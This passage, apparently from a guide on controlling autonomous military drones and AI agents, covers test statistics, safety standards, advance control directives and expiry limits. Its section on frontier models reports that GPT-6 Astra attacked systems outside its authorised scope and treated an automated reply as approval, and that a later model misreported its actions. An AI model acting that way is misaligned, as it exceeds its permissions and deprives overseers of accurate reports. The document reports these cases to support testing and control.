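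Criminal law leaves a gap, though it is narrower than the one Sparrow describes. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and courts disagree about whether recklessness is enough. A commander who was merely careless with a drone may not have committed a war crime, although American military law could still punish her for dereliction of duty. Responsibility can also be spread among so many people that nobody feels it. Three senior officials, a lawyer, a software company and an admiral may all have approved part of the patrol, and each could reasonably have assumed that another had checked whether the drones could recognise a ferry. Planners can reduce this problem by recording, before the first sortie, who accepted which risk and on what evidence.

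## Testing how far a system can be controlled

An officer who accepts the risk of a patrol needs to know how large that risk is, and for new software most of the evidence has to come from tests. An ordinary weapons test measures performance, such as how often a missile hits its target. For a system under partial control, planners also need to know how often it takes unauthorized actions and whether anyone can stop it in time.

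### What to measure

For the patrol drones, testers would need to find out how often a drone leaves its authorised scope, whether it obeys an order to stop or a changed order, what it does without a communications link, and how an enemy can mislead it. The measures below are suggestions for this example and don't come from any armed force's test plan.

| Subject | What testers do | What they record |
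|---|---|---|
| Leaving scope | Set up encounters in which crossing a limit would help the drone finish its task | Crossings, and attempted crossings that a safeguard blocked |
| Stop orders | Send them at random moments, including just before the drone fires | Time from order to effect, especially in the slowest cases |
| Changed orders | Alter the patrol area or the target list during a sortie | Any later action that follows the old order |
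| Lost link | Cut, delay and restore the link at different moments, including during an attack | Whether and how fast the drone enters its fallback state, and what it does on reconnection |
| Deception | Give a separate team time and money to fool the drone with decoys, jamming and false reports | Which tricks work, and how much effort each one took |

The number of scope failures is meaningful only as a share of the opportunities for them. If a drone flies 600 sorties but comes near a neighbouring country's waters in only 12, it has had 12 chances to enter them. Blocked attempts also count as failures. If a software fence stops the drone at the border five times, the fence has worked, but the drone will probably cross if the fence ever fails.

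An average response time can hide the delays that matter most. If a drone obeys 49 stop orders in 2 seconds each but takes 60 seconds to obey the fiftieth, its average is just over 3 seconds. That average looks acceptable, but the drone could sink a ferry during the 60-second delay.

Testers should run separate trials of reconnection. An operator might send "follow the boat ahead of you" just as the link drops. If the order waits in a queue and arrives ten minutes later, a different boat may be ahead, and the system could follow the wrong one.

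### Verification, validation and operational testing

Verification checks whether a system meets its written specification. Validation checks whether a system that meets the specification does what its users need. In operational testing, ordinary crews use the system in the most realistic conditions possible, with other people playing the enemy.

Suppose the specification requires a drone patrolling a strait for smugglers to turn for home within ten seconds of losing its link. Engineers can verify this by cutting the link a few hundred times and timing the turn. Validation might show that the requirement itself is wrong, because smugglers could clear the strait of drones with a cheap jammer. An operational test might reveal a problem that nobody had anticipated, such as a tired operator who regains contact with a homebound drone, assumes it has malfunctioned and sends it straight back into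 the jamming.

Passing one kind of test is weak evidence that a system will pass the others. Planners should be especially wary when a supplier offers verification results, which are the easiest to produce, as proof that a system is ready for a patrol.

Richard and colleagues also separate testing from the decision to field a system. Testers produce data, evaluators judge it against stated criteria, and an authority outside the test organisation then weighs that judgement against military need, cost and schedule. An admiral can reasonably use a drone that did badly in tests if the alternative is worse, but she shouldn't ask the testers to change their result to make the decision look easier.

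### What 600 clean trials prove

Suppose testers fly 600 sorties and no drone leaves its scope. The true failure rate may be zero, but it may also be small enough for 600 sorties to have missed it. If each sortie fails with probability *p*, and the sorties are independent, the chance of *n* clean sorties in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

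(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

p ≈ 3 / n

For 600 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/600, or 0.5 per cent. If the drones failed more often than that, the chance of 600 clean sorties would have been less than 5 per cent. But a failure rate of 0.5 per cent would mean about 6 failures in the month's 1,200 sorties.

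| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Expected failures in 1,200 sorties at that rate | Chance of a month without failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 60 | Practically none |
| 600 | 0.5% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 3,600 | 0.08% | 1 | 37% |
| 34,000 | 0.009% | 0.1 | 90% |

These are the worst failure rates that the tests leave plausible, and the drones may do far better. Still, a planner who wants good evidence that the month will probably pass without a failure needs about 34,000 clean trials, which would take forty drones more than two years at one test sortie each per day.

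The bound is also much looser for rare situations. If the link fails in one test sortie out of twenty, as it does on the patrol, only 30 of the 600 trials show what the drones do without it. Thirty trials without a failure give a bound of nearly 10 per cent, which would allow almost 6 failures in the month's 60 lost-link sorties. Deliberately cutting the link in 300 sorties would lower the bound to 1 per cent if none failed. Testers should copy the real mix of conditions only if they want one overall rate. If they want to learn about the dangerous cases, they should spend most of their trials on them.

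A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, which for 600 trials means nine or ten expected failures in the month. Fixing the fault means restarting the count, because the drones flew the 599 successful sorties with the old software.

Planners also need to see every test, including the abandoned ones. If the true failure rate is 0.5 per cent, about one in twenty batches of 600 trials will have no failures by chance. A supplier that runs ten batches has about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one with no failures, and could report only that one.

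### Why the real risk may be higher

The 3/*n* rule applies only to independent trials, and trials of drones that share software are rarely independent. Suppose testers fly 30 drones a day for 20 days. If fog triggers a flaw, it will probably affect every drone that flies that day. In the extreme case, where all the drones succeed or fail together each day, the testers have run 20 independent trials rather than 600. The upper bound is then 14 per cent of days, or about four bad days in a 30-day patrol. If 40 drones fail on each bad day, the upper bound for the patrol is more than 160 failures instead of 6.

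Most faults would be less closely linked than that. If the correlation between sorties on the same day is only 0.1, each day's 30 sorties provide about as much information as 8 independent ones, and about 23 failures could still occur in the month. Richard and colleagues cite statistical research showing that dependent errors can make results look more certain than they are, even when the average is right. Spreading the trials over more days, places and seasons helps far more than flying more drones on the same afternoon.

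The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the tests. If testers never flew the drones in fog, and one sortie in ten encounters it, the tests provide no evidence about 120 of the month's 1,200 sorties. Planners can keep the drones in port when it is foggy so that the evidence still applies, though this reduces coverage somewhat.

Testing against an enemy is harder than testing against fog because an enemy looks for the conditions that cause failure. A pattern of lights that confuses the drones might occur by chance once in 100,000 sorties, but a smuggler who discovers it could use it every night. Random trials cannot put a limit on the failure rate in that case, however many are run. The deception team's results are best read as a list of known weaknesses, which may be short only because the team had a small budget.

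After a software update, testers should in principle start counting trials again from zero. That would be excessive for a change to the colour of the operator's screen, and engineers can keep some of the old evidence if they can show that a change doesn't affect the behaviour being tested. But a new recognition model may identify most boats better and a few much worse, so testers need to repeat the old trials and add new ones.

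An agent that keeps a memory can change without a software update. Richard and colleagues imagine one that maintains a naval task group's picture of the surrounding sea from one watch to the next. It passes on its own inferences along with the sensor observations, and the relieving officer can't tell them apart. Its version number hasn't changed since it was tested, so nothing in current practice prompts anyone to retest it.

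Finally, the calculation counts only failures that the testers notice. If they catch four out of five failures, 600 apparently clean trials allow 7 or 8 failures in the month instead of 6. Testers will find it much harder to notice that an agent recommended an acceptable target for a terrible reason than that a drone crossed a border, which is visible on a chart.

### Testing AI agents in headquarters

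In August 2026, Richard and colleagues published a study of how much confidence existing test methods can justify in AI agents for military command and control. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO organisations, and interviewed about a dozen experts they found through personal contacts. They identified eight assumptions behind the practices, such as that repeated trials come from a stable process and that a system's objective stays fixed during a test. They concluded that AI agents weaken all eight assumptions.

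Testers usually save effort by sorting similar actions into a class and trying one example from it, but this can miss actions with very different consequences. In one hypothetical case, an agent that allocates forces proposes two moves. One sends a maintenance unit from one support area to another. The other removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack starts. Both moves are "unit reassignments", so testers might try the first and never see the second.

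Richard and colleagues don't think testers can currently support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe", so they propose ten narrower claims. The table covers six that relate to control.

| Claim | Proposed check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can do a stated job in stated conditions | Sample scenarios from a declared range of conditions, as developers of self-driving cars do | A battlefield is harder to describe in advance than a road |
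| Testers can recognise a bad plan behind an acceptable answer | Grade every step, including the tools used and their order | Cost, and the lack of a single correct path |
| Software blocks the most dangerous actions | Compare each proposed action with written rules before it takes effect | A mission goal is vaguer than a rule that software can enforce |
| Testers can tell a real change from ordinary variation | Repeat one task many times from the same starting memory | A good average can hide erratic behaviour in particular cases |
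| Corrections reach everything that depends on them | Withdraw a fact or permission and trace what still relies on it | Harm may occur before the last copy disappears |
| Agents that are safe separately are safe together | Attack the whole group of agents at once | Nobody has published a standard procedure |

The check on corrections is probably the most useful one for the strait. Suppose the targeting agent ashore gives part of its work to two subagents, one that tracks boats and one that drafts attack options. An officer learns that a grey vessel is a ferry and corrects the record. The agent acknowledges the correction, and the tracking screen changes. Testers should then wait an hour and check whether the ferry still appears among the attack options, because the drafting subagent may have copied the old label before the correction. They should also measure how long the correction takes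 to reach every copy.

Grading every step by hand takes so long that developers increasingly use another language model as the judge. Richard and colleagues advise against relying on such a judge for certification. In the first benchmark that compared judges with expert assessments of agents' work, no judge did well on every kind of task. In another experiment, changing an agent's stated reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' rate of false positives by up to 90 per cent. A judge can still help testers choose which records to read first when there are thousands.

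The evidence for testing agents together is stronger, though it comes from outside the military. Richard and colleagues describe an experiment in which an attacker who combined two models got unsafe results 43 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent using either model alone. Separate certificates for the tracking subagent and the attack-options subagent would therefore be poor evidence of how the two behave together.

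Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from how agents work and what the documents describe, without testing any agents. Classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. Many of the methods they suggest come from preprints, and researchers have not validated them in a headquarters. Richard and colleagues do not say how much an agent's behaviour must change before someone should retest or withdraw it. They also do not cover methods for showing that an operator can supervise an agent effectively, which they call the largest remaining gap. A planner can use the ten claims as questions for a supplier, but a supplier that answered all ten would still have to show that its methods work.

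### Out-of-scope action in frontier models

In September 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute published a test of whether OpenAI's models stay within their authorised scope. The models worked on a security task inside a simulation, with the filters that normally block cyber attacks switched off. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The testers then explicitly limited the model to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated targets outside the list.

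Astra often asked for permission before acting. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even while noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A busy officer can easily send an equally vague answer. Tests of a military agent should therefore include unclear replies, late replies and silence, to check that the agent treats none of them as approval.

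Help Net Security doesn't give the number of runs behind these percentages. If there were 48, which would fit both figures, GPT-5.5 could have a true rate of about 6 per cent and still show no cases. AISI's main reservation was that a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a simulation, which could make the real rate higher or lower.

How often a model leaves its scope also depends heavily on the test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6 per cent of runs in a separate set of AISI cyber tests, where cheating meant taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach the goal. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the same model went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time in a test by OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol has therefore scored 6.3, 12.6 and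 48 per cent on three tests of roughly the same behaviour, and no single score can be treated as its general rate of leaving scope.

The tests even differ on which model is better. OpenAI reported that Astra was stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and in the test that Socket quotes, Astra's rate was 0 per cent. But in AISI's simulation, Astra did much worse than its predecessor. Both results can be right because the tasks differed. A planner who had seen only one result would have chosen the wrong model for some jobs.

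Some of the variation may come from how clearly testers state the scope. In another AISI evaluation, agents took unsanctioned actions after testers named the networks in scope but didn't tell the agents how they were allowed to use the open internet. According to OpenAI, AISI identified this omission as a possible contributing cause. An order to a drone that lists permitted targets but not permitted waters would have the same fault.

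OpenAI had planned to release a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

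Leaving scope is worse when an agent also misreports what it did, because a monitor who relies on its reports will conclude that it stayed within scope. An agent that reports the breach gives the operator a chance to respond. Axios notes that models in AISI's earlier tests often failed to admit cheating when testers asked about it. Testers should therefore score a system from independent records, such as radar tracks and network logs, and use its own account only to measure its honesty.

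GPT-6.1 Astra had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI finds it hard to train a model to push through obstacles while staying within its permissions. A navy may face the same trade-off if it asks for more persistent drones. If an update helps drones complete more patrols, that is a good reason to test again whether they obey stop orders and stay within borders.

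Both findings concern general-purpose models doing computer tasks, so neither gives a failure rate for any fielded military system. AISI switched off safeguards to measure what the model would do without them, and a military version might have different training, tools and restrictions. The patrol drones' navigation software may have nothing in common with a language model. The findings are more relevant to the targeting agent ashore if its developers built it on a model of this kind, but even then they are only a reason to test it. Wood and colleagues add that the context and limits of use usually matter more than the system itself in deciding whether forces may use it.

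A newer model can be worse at staying in scope than the one it replaces, so the next version of a military agent may not be easier to control, even if it is more capable.

### Fielding early or waiting for a threshold

Planners can get some of the evidence they want only from real operations. No test range has the strait's mix of ferries, smugglers and bad radio reception, and an enemy won't reveal its best tricks until it has something to gain by fooling the drones. Waiting also has drawbacks. While testers work through 34,000 sorties, sailors carry out the patrol in crewed boats, and after two years both the drones' software and the enemy's jammers will have changed. Richard and colleagues accept that some evidence has to come from service, and want armed forces to keep revisiting the decision to field an agent.

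A fixed test can also go out of date quickly. AISI's specialists had planned to use their most advanced cyber test for several months. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in late 2026, completed it in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. That test measured ability, so a high score meant more danger. A control test that never changes can also go out of date, because suppliers can learn to pass it.

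The main argument for a fixed threshold is that organisations find it hard to reject a system they have already committed to using. A navy that has bought forty drones and announced a patrol will be under pressure to accept whatever results it gets. A number agreed beforehand, such as no unauthorised attacks in 3,600 trials, is harder to dismiss. Directive 3000.09 sets no such number, so someone would have to choose one for each weapon and each kind of failure.

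Finding faults by using the system also works badly when the faults are rare and serious. If the drones make an unauthorised attack once in 1,000 sorties, there is a 30 per cent chance that the first month will pass without one. Officers may take that month as proof that the drones are safe and loosen the limits. When the fault does appear, it could kill passengers on a ferry.

The case for early use is convincing for actions that people can reverse, such as watching a boat, following it or choosing a route. If a drone follows the wrong boat, the operators lose a few hours. The case for a threshold is much stronger for firing, because nobody can undo a mistaken shot and a shared flaw could repeat it across the fleet before anyone works out what happened.

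Planners can gather the evidence for the threshold during early service. The forty drones could patrol unarmed for three months, recording every attack they would have made, while officers check those records against what the boats turned out to be. That would produce about 3,600 sorties in the actual patrol area with the actual radios. If none included a wrongful attack, the upper bound would be about one wrongful attack per month of armed patrols by all forty drones, provided the sorties were close to independent. The navy could then arm four drones instead of forty, so that a flaw the trial missed would do less damage.

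Before each stage, the planner should write down which version of the software the evidence covers, what result would stop the programme, what changes would invalidate the evidence, and who decides. Richard and colleagues recommend the last two for any uncertainty that testing can't remove. Even a careful unarmed trial will leave some uncertainty, because crews may steer differently around a drone that carries missiles, and an enemy who has found a way to fool the drones has good reason not to use it until the drones are armed.

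## Deciding what to delegate and within what limits

A drone patrol involves many decisions, such as where to look, which boat to follow and whether to fire. Some mistakes might only waste an hour while others might sink a ferry, so a planner who still has doubts about the drones after testing can delegate some decisions and keep the rest. She first rates each decision, then writes the order, then sets limits that will hold when nobody ashore can reach the drones.

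### Rating each decision

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, already gives American engineers a method for judging how much care software needs when it controls dangerous equipment. The Pentagon amended the standard in September 2023, and GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists the amended version as current. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard but had not yet decided whether to revise it.

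For most hazards, engineers combine the severity of a possible accident with its probability. The standard doesn't let them rely on this for software, because they can't use past records to estimate how often a single software function will fail, as they might for a pump. Instead, they consider severity and how much control the software has over the hardware.

Severity has four levels. *Catastrophic* means a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. *Critical* includes a permanent partial disability, injuries that could put three or more people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million. *Marginal* includes an injury that makes someone miss a day of work or a loss of at least $100,000, and *negligible* covers anything less severe.

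The degree of control has five categories. The examples here come from the strait, not from the standard.

| Category | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, and nothing else can detect a fault and step in | A drone with no link picks a boat and attacks it |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls the hardware, but an independent safeguard has time to step in | A drone chooses its route, and a separate device keeps it above a minimum height |
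| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues a command that someone or something else must complete, with several independent safeguards | A missile launches only if an operator approves and a separate lock opens |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator, who does not have to act to prevent an accident | A program suggests which boats deserve a closer look |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over dangerous hardware and supplies no safety information | A program schedules the cleaning of the hangar |

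Engineers combine the two ratings into an index from 1 to 5, where a lower number means more work. At index 1 they must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. They can skip the code analysis at index 2, and the design analysis as well at index 3. At index 4 they only have to run safety tests, and at index 5 they don't have to do anything more.

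The next table gives illustrative ratings for four of the drones' decisions. A navy's own engineers might rate them differently. While the link works, an operator approves every warning and every shot, and checks the drones' labels against shore radar and the ferries' transponders.

| Decision | Worst mistake considered | Severity | With the link | Without the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The drone flies into the sea, a loss of $2 million | Critical | Category 2, index 2 | Category 2, index 2 |
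| Tracking | The drone labels a ferry as an attacker, and the weapon relies on the label | Catastrophic | Category 3, index 2 | Category 1, index 1 |
| Warning | A startled helmsman runs aground, and a sailor misses work | Marginal | Category 3, index 4 | Category 1, index 3 |
| Firing | The drone sinks a ferry | Catastrophic | Category 3, index 2 | Category 1, index 1 |

Tracking a boat gets the same rating as firing on it because a wrong label can lead directly to a wrong shot. "Warning" here means a radio call or a light. A warning shot counts as firing because it can kill someone.

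When the link fails, three of the four decisions move into the autonomous category. The link fails in only one sortie in twenty, but engineers still have to do the work for the right-hand column because nobody can correct a mistake during those sorties. Search keeps its rating because the device that holds the drone above a minimum height works without an operator. The planner can take the same approach to firing by adding a separate lock that disconnects the launcher whenever the link drops. The drone then cannot kill anyone because of a wrong label until the link returns.

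A working link doesn't guarantee a better rating either. Suppose the drone fires after 20 seconds unless an operator overrides it. If she needs 25 seconds to do that, the firing decision is in category 1 however good the radio is.

The severity scale has two weaknesses for this purpose. It gives any fatal accident its highest rating, catastrophic, so one that kills a lone fisherman is rated the same as one that kills 300 ferry passengers. It also leaves out political consequences. A drone that strays across a neighbour's border without hurting anyone or damaging anything would rate as negligible, yet the neighbour might respond with force. The standard allows programmes to adapt the tables with formal approval. A planner would do well to ask for a level above catastrophic and a separate rating for incidents with other states.

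The index sets how much work engineers should do before anyone relies on the software. It doesn't measure risk, and the work may show that the software is dangerous. The standard has no specific guidance on machine learning, and some of this work will reveal little about a trained network, which engineers can't read like ordinary code. The results of the sea trials are therefore better evidence about the drones' recognition software than a review of its code.

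The targeting agent ashore is harder to classify. It only provides information, so a supplier might call it "influential", which would give it an index of 3 even where a mistake could kill. But if it has already removed 27 of 30 boats from the officer's screen, she depends on it far more than that label implies. A planner can rate the agent more accurately by assuming it is wrong and asking how the officer would find out. If she has no other source, the agent needs as much scrutiny as the software that fires.

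Given these ratings, the planner can delegate search with few reservations, and tracking too as long as the launcher is locked. Delegating simple warnings is a reasonable risk. Firing without a link should stay forbidden unless the commander expects an attack so sudden and deadly that waiting for the link would be worse. The rest of the example assumes she expects such an attack, because limits matter most in that case.

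### Writing the order

The order for a machine needs a purpose, a list of forbidden outcomes, a permission level for each function and the names of the people who may change those levels.

An order for a drone patrol should state the patrol's purpose, even though most drone software can't use it. Operators need the purpose to notice when the patrol no longer makes sense, and investigators need it afterwards to judge whether the drone's permissions were reasonable.

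Forbidden outcomes are results the drones must not cause, even if avoiding them means failing the task. Describing the result is safer than describing the action. "Do not enter the neighbour's waters" would still allow a drone to fire a missile across the border, so the planner should write "no missile may land in the neighbour's waters".

A drone also needs a way to recognise the outcome it must avoid. "Never hit a ferry" won't help if the recognition software misidentifies a ferry as a warship. The planner can add a rule based on a simpler property that a sensor can measure. Suppose the attackers' speedboats are about 10 metres long and the smallest ferry is 40. A rule against firing at anything longer than 20 metres protects the ferries even if the recognition software fails, and it still works after the company paints them grey. The rule won't protect a small fishing boat, and it will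 stop the drone from firing at an attacker in a larger vessel.

The permission levels do for each function roughly what hold, tight and free do for a weapon. One version for the strait might be:

| Function | With the link | Without the link | Who may loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Act freely inside the patrol area | Act freely inside the patrol area | Watch officer |
| Tracking | Act freely and report each new label | Follow a boat for up to ten minutes, then return to searching | Watch officer |
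| Warning | Ask first | One recorded radio warning per boat | Patrol commander |
| Firing | Ask first | Never, unless the admiral has signed a directive that allows it | Admiral |

The last column covers only loosening a permission, which may get people killed if an officer does it by mistake. Anyone on watch should be able to tighten one, since doing that by mistake would only lose some coverage of the strait. No program should be able to loosen its own permissions or another program's. The planner should treat a software update as a loosening until testers have shown otherwise, since a new model may act differently under the same written order.

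The order must also settle which part takes priority when two parts conflict. Forbidden outcomes should override permissions, and permissions should override the purpose. If the order doesn't cover a situation, the drone goes to its fallback state. The human captain had more freedom. When she saw speedboats harassing a tanker outside her channel, the purpose of the patrol justified leaving her assigned task. A drone under this order would stay where it was. If the planner wants it to help the tanker, she has to anticipate the case and write it into the order.

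### Advance control directives

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for periods when nobody can supervise a system. People decide beforehand, with time to think and consult experts, what the system may do during those periods. Devitt takes the idea from medicine, where patients have used advance care directives since the 1970s to refuse treatments, such as tube feeding, that doctors might otherwise give them when they are too ill to decide.

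A lost link is only one reason people may be unable to judge. Devitt is more concerned with time. A commander may have too many machines to follow at once, or they may act faster than she can think. They may also act so slowly that her attention wanders, as it would during weeks of undersea surveillance in which almost nothing happens.

Her remedy is to have engineers change the system's speed in simulation. They slow down a fast system until the commander can work through each decision, and speed up a slow one so that the important moments come close together. A team that includes lawyers, engineers and people with operational experience goes through the scenarios with the commander. They then write down which actions the system may take and what conditions must hold first. The system keeps a record of what it did and sends it when contact returns.

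Devitt suggests that the directive cover nine topics. It should describe the system and its weaknesses, the weather and terrain the system can cope with, the missions it may carry out, the legal rules, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It should also divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the commander, and cover safety procedures, damaged machines and record keeping.

An admiral's directive for the strait might let a drone that has lost its link fire at a boat under 20 metres long if the boat is heading for a tanker at more than 30 knots and has ignored a recorded warning. The permission might apply only in daylight, with fewer than 50 boats in the channel, and for five minutes after the last contact. If the link failed during a sailing regatta and the drone counted 200 boats, it would not be allowed to fire, because the conditions would no longer match those the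 admiral considered. Devitt wants systems to check for such differences between the directive's assumptions and what their sensors detect.

A directive also has to deal with inaction. Devitt asks whether an uncrewed vessel should give away its position to help people on a stranded boat. In the strait, the admiral would have to decide what a drone should do about survivors in the water after it sinks a boat. If she leaves this out, the drone will probably continue its patrol.

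A commander's signature means little if she didn't understand what she was signing. Misleading or incomplete information can undermine a patient's directive, and Devitt applies the same standard to commanders. An admiral who saw only the successful trials has not freely accepted the risk. Devitt thinks that higher commanders can work from a good summary, but that the one who signs needs to know the system very well.

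Devitt acknowledges a large body of evidence that medical directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because a dying patient's condition changes quickly and nobody can foresee every choice. She is more hopeful about machines, because people can restrict them to a few functions and a machine can't change its mind about the agreement.

Unlike a drone that follows scripted rules, an agent built on a language model has to interpret a directive each time it acts. In the AI Security Institute's simulation, GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as permission. A directive for such an agent therefore needs a separate mechanism to enforce it.

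The comparison with medicine also breaks down because a patient consents to risks to her own body, while an admiral accepts risks on behalf of other people, such as the passengers on a ferry. Devitt considers the objection that a commander has less at stake than a patient, and replies that the commander may face legal responsibility and lasting moral distress. Those are good reasons for the admiral to be careful, but the passengers still have no say in the decision. Making someone on the planning team responsible for arguing their side would partly address this.

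More detail does not necessarily make a directive better. Devitt mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. A directive with 500 branches would have the same weakness, and few admirals would read all of it. Devitt proposes a method but offers no trial of it and no list of acceptable limits, so planners have no evidence yet on how long a useful directive should be. A short list of permissions with a safe fallback state is at least easier to check.

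### Limits that hold without an operator

The safety standard ranks ways of reducing a hazard from most to least effective. The best is to choose a design without the hazard. The next best is to change the design, followed by adding devices that interrupt an accident, then alarms, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Engineers should avoid relying on that final group alone for anything that could kill or seriously injure people.

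In the strait, leaving the missiles off removes the hazard of a wrongful shot, and a smaller warhead reduces it. A lock on the launcher can interrupt an attack. An alarm ashore works only if somebody hears it. An instruction to watch the screen carefully is the weakest protection.

The 2023 amendment grew out of a Pentagon plan to reduce civilian harm. According to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, the plan called for safety reviews of future weapons to consider ways of making a weapon safe, aborting an attack after launch and adjusting the size of an explosion. The amendment was more modest, defining civilian harm and adding civilian-harm requirements to the examples of requirements that a programme must identify. Hales lists no change to the software tables.

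A lock works best if it is independent of the software it restrains. It can be a small device between the targeting computer and the launcher, with its own clock, shot counter and position sensor. It passes on a command to fire only if all readings are within limits. Because it doesn't have to recognise boats, engineers can test it much more thoroughly than a neural network. A supplier can also update the network without changing the lock.

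Directive 3000.09 already requires limits on time and area but leaves the values to the commander. For the lost-link permission in the admiral's directive, they might be:

| Limit | Setting | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Permission to fire lapses five minutes after the last contact | An enemy who waits |
| Area | Fire only from 8 kilometres or more inside the border, if the missile can fly 8 kilometres | False satellite signals |
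| Target class | Boats under 20 metres, closing on a tanker at more than 30 knots | A harmless speedboat on the wrong course |
| Number | Two shots for the whole formation | Decoys |
| Fallback state | Lock the launcher, keep watching, and go home when fuel runs low | Jamming, which still removes the missiles from the patrol |

The time limit and the shot limit are the most dependable of these limits because enforcing them requires almost no information about the outside world. The limit on target class is the least dependable because the drone has to estimate a boat's length and infer its intentions from a distance. A planner who is unsure about the recognition software should therefore tighten the time and shot limits first.

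Permission to fire should expire unless operators renew it. If drones may fire until somebody withdraws permission, a broken communications link leaves them free to fire for the rest of the sortie. If a shore station has to renew the permission every five minutes, it runs out within five minutes of the link breaking.

Different functions can have different fallback states. If the launcher locks but the drone stays and keeps recording, smugglers gain much less from jamming the link than they would if the drone flew home, because once it returns the navy will still learn who crossed the strait.

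### What the law of mines requires

States have written expiry rules before, for weapons that nobody controls after release. The 1907 Hague Convention on automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, prohibits unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes must become harmless if they miss.

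Each of these rules has a counterpart for the drones. Losing the link to a drone is like losing control of a drifting mine. A drone that leaves its patrol area is like a mine that has broken its mooring. And a drone whose approved target escapes should not look for another, just as a torpedo that misses one ship should not sink a different one.

A time limit has to suit the speed of the weapon, so the one-hour limit for a drifting mine is too long for the drones. In an hour, a mine in a two-knot current drifts two nautical miles, while a drone flying at 100 knots covers 100. Forty drones carrying four missiles each, with each drone firing one missile every ten minutes, would use up all 160 missiles in 40 minutes.

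*Amended Protocol II* (1996), an international agreement on land mines, sets maximum failure rates as well as deadlines for anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance, for example by aircraft or artillery, and for others laid outside marked and guarded areas. No more than 10 per cent of these mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that disables it by using up an essential part, such as a battery. With both features, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

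For 10,000 mines, this means that up to 1,000 could survive the first deadline but no more than 10 could still work at the second. If the two mechanisms fail independently, a backup that fails 1 per cent of the time is enough:

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

Suppose the timer that ends a drone's permission to fire fails 10 per cent of the time, the most the protocol allows for the self-destruct mechanism. In the month's 60 lost-link sorties, about six drones would keep their permission too long. If the launcher also runs on its own small battery, which lasts only a few minutes without a signal from shore, and this backup fails 1 per cent of the time, the expected number falls to 0.06. The calculation doesn't hold if both mechanisms depend on the same clock, because one fault could then make both fail.

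Planners should prefer mechanisms that need power or a message to keep a weapon live, and that leave it harmless when either one stops. A battery makes a good backup because it runs down even if everything else fails, whereas a self-destruct charge works only if it receives a signal and explodes.

Weapons may fail far more often on a battlefield than their stated failure rates suggest. American forces reportedly laid about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the Gulf War of 1991. At the stated failure rate of 0.01 per cent, about 12 should have failed. *Lessons Learned Using Landmines in War with Iraq*, by the Washington watchdog Project On Government Oversight, cites GAO's *Military Operations* (2002) as reporting that a clearance contractor found 1,977 failed mines in one of seven sectors of Kuwait. That would be about 1.7 per cent of all the mines laid, or some 165 times the expected number,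 without counting the other six sectors.

The Department of Defense disputed these figures, telling the auditors that their draft confused unexploded ordnance with landmines and so overstated the failure rate. A mine that failed to explode may also have had a flat battery and no longer worked as a mine. But even if nine-tenths of the contractor's finds were something else, the remainder would be well over a dozen times the promised total. Navies should test expiry mechanisms in salt water, heat and vibration. To show that a mechanism fails no more than once in 1,000 times, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure.

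Neither agreement applies to armed drones. The 1996 protocol covers land mines and excludes anti-ship mines. The 1907 convention covers only contact mines and torpedoes, and it applies only if every state in the war has joined it. The legal article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war, although it has influenced customary law on sea mines. These precedents show that governments can agree on expiry rules in terms that engineers can measure, but they are weaker evidence that such rules save lives.

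### How much harm a fault can do before a stop

Suppose one software fault makes all forty drones fire at harmless boats, six times an hour each. If it takes *t* hours to stop them, the average number of shots is

N × r × t

where *N* is the number of drones and *r* is how often each one fires per hour. For a stop that takes two and a half minutes, this gives

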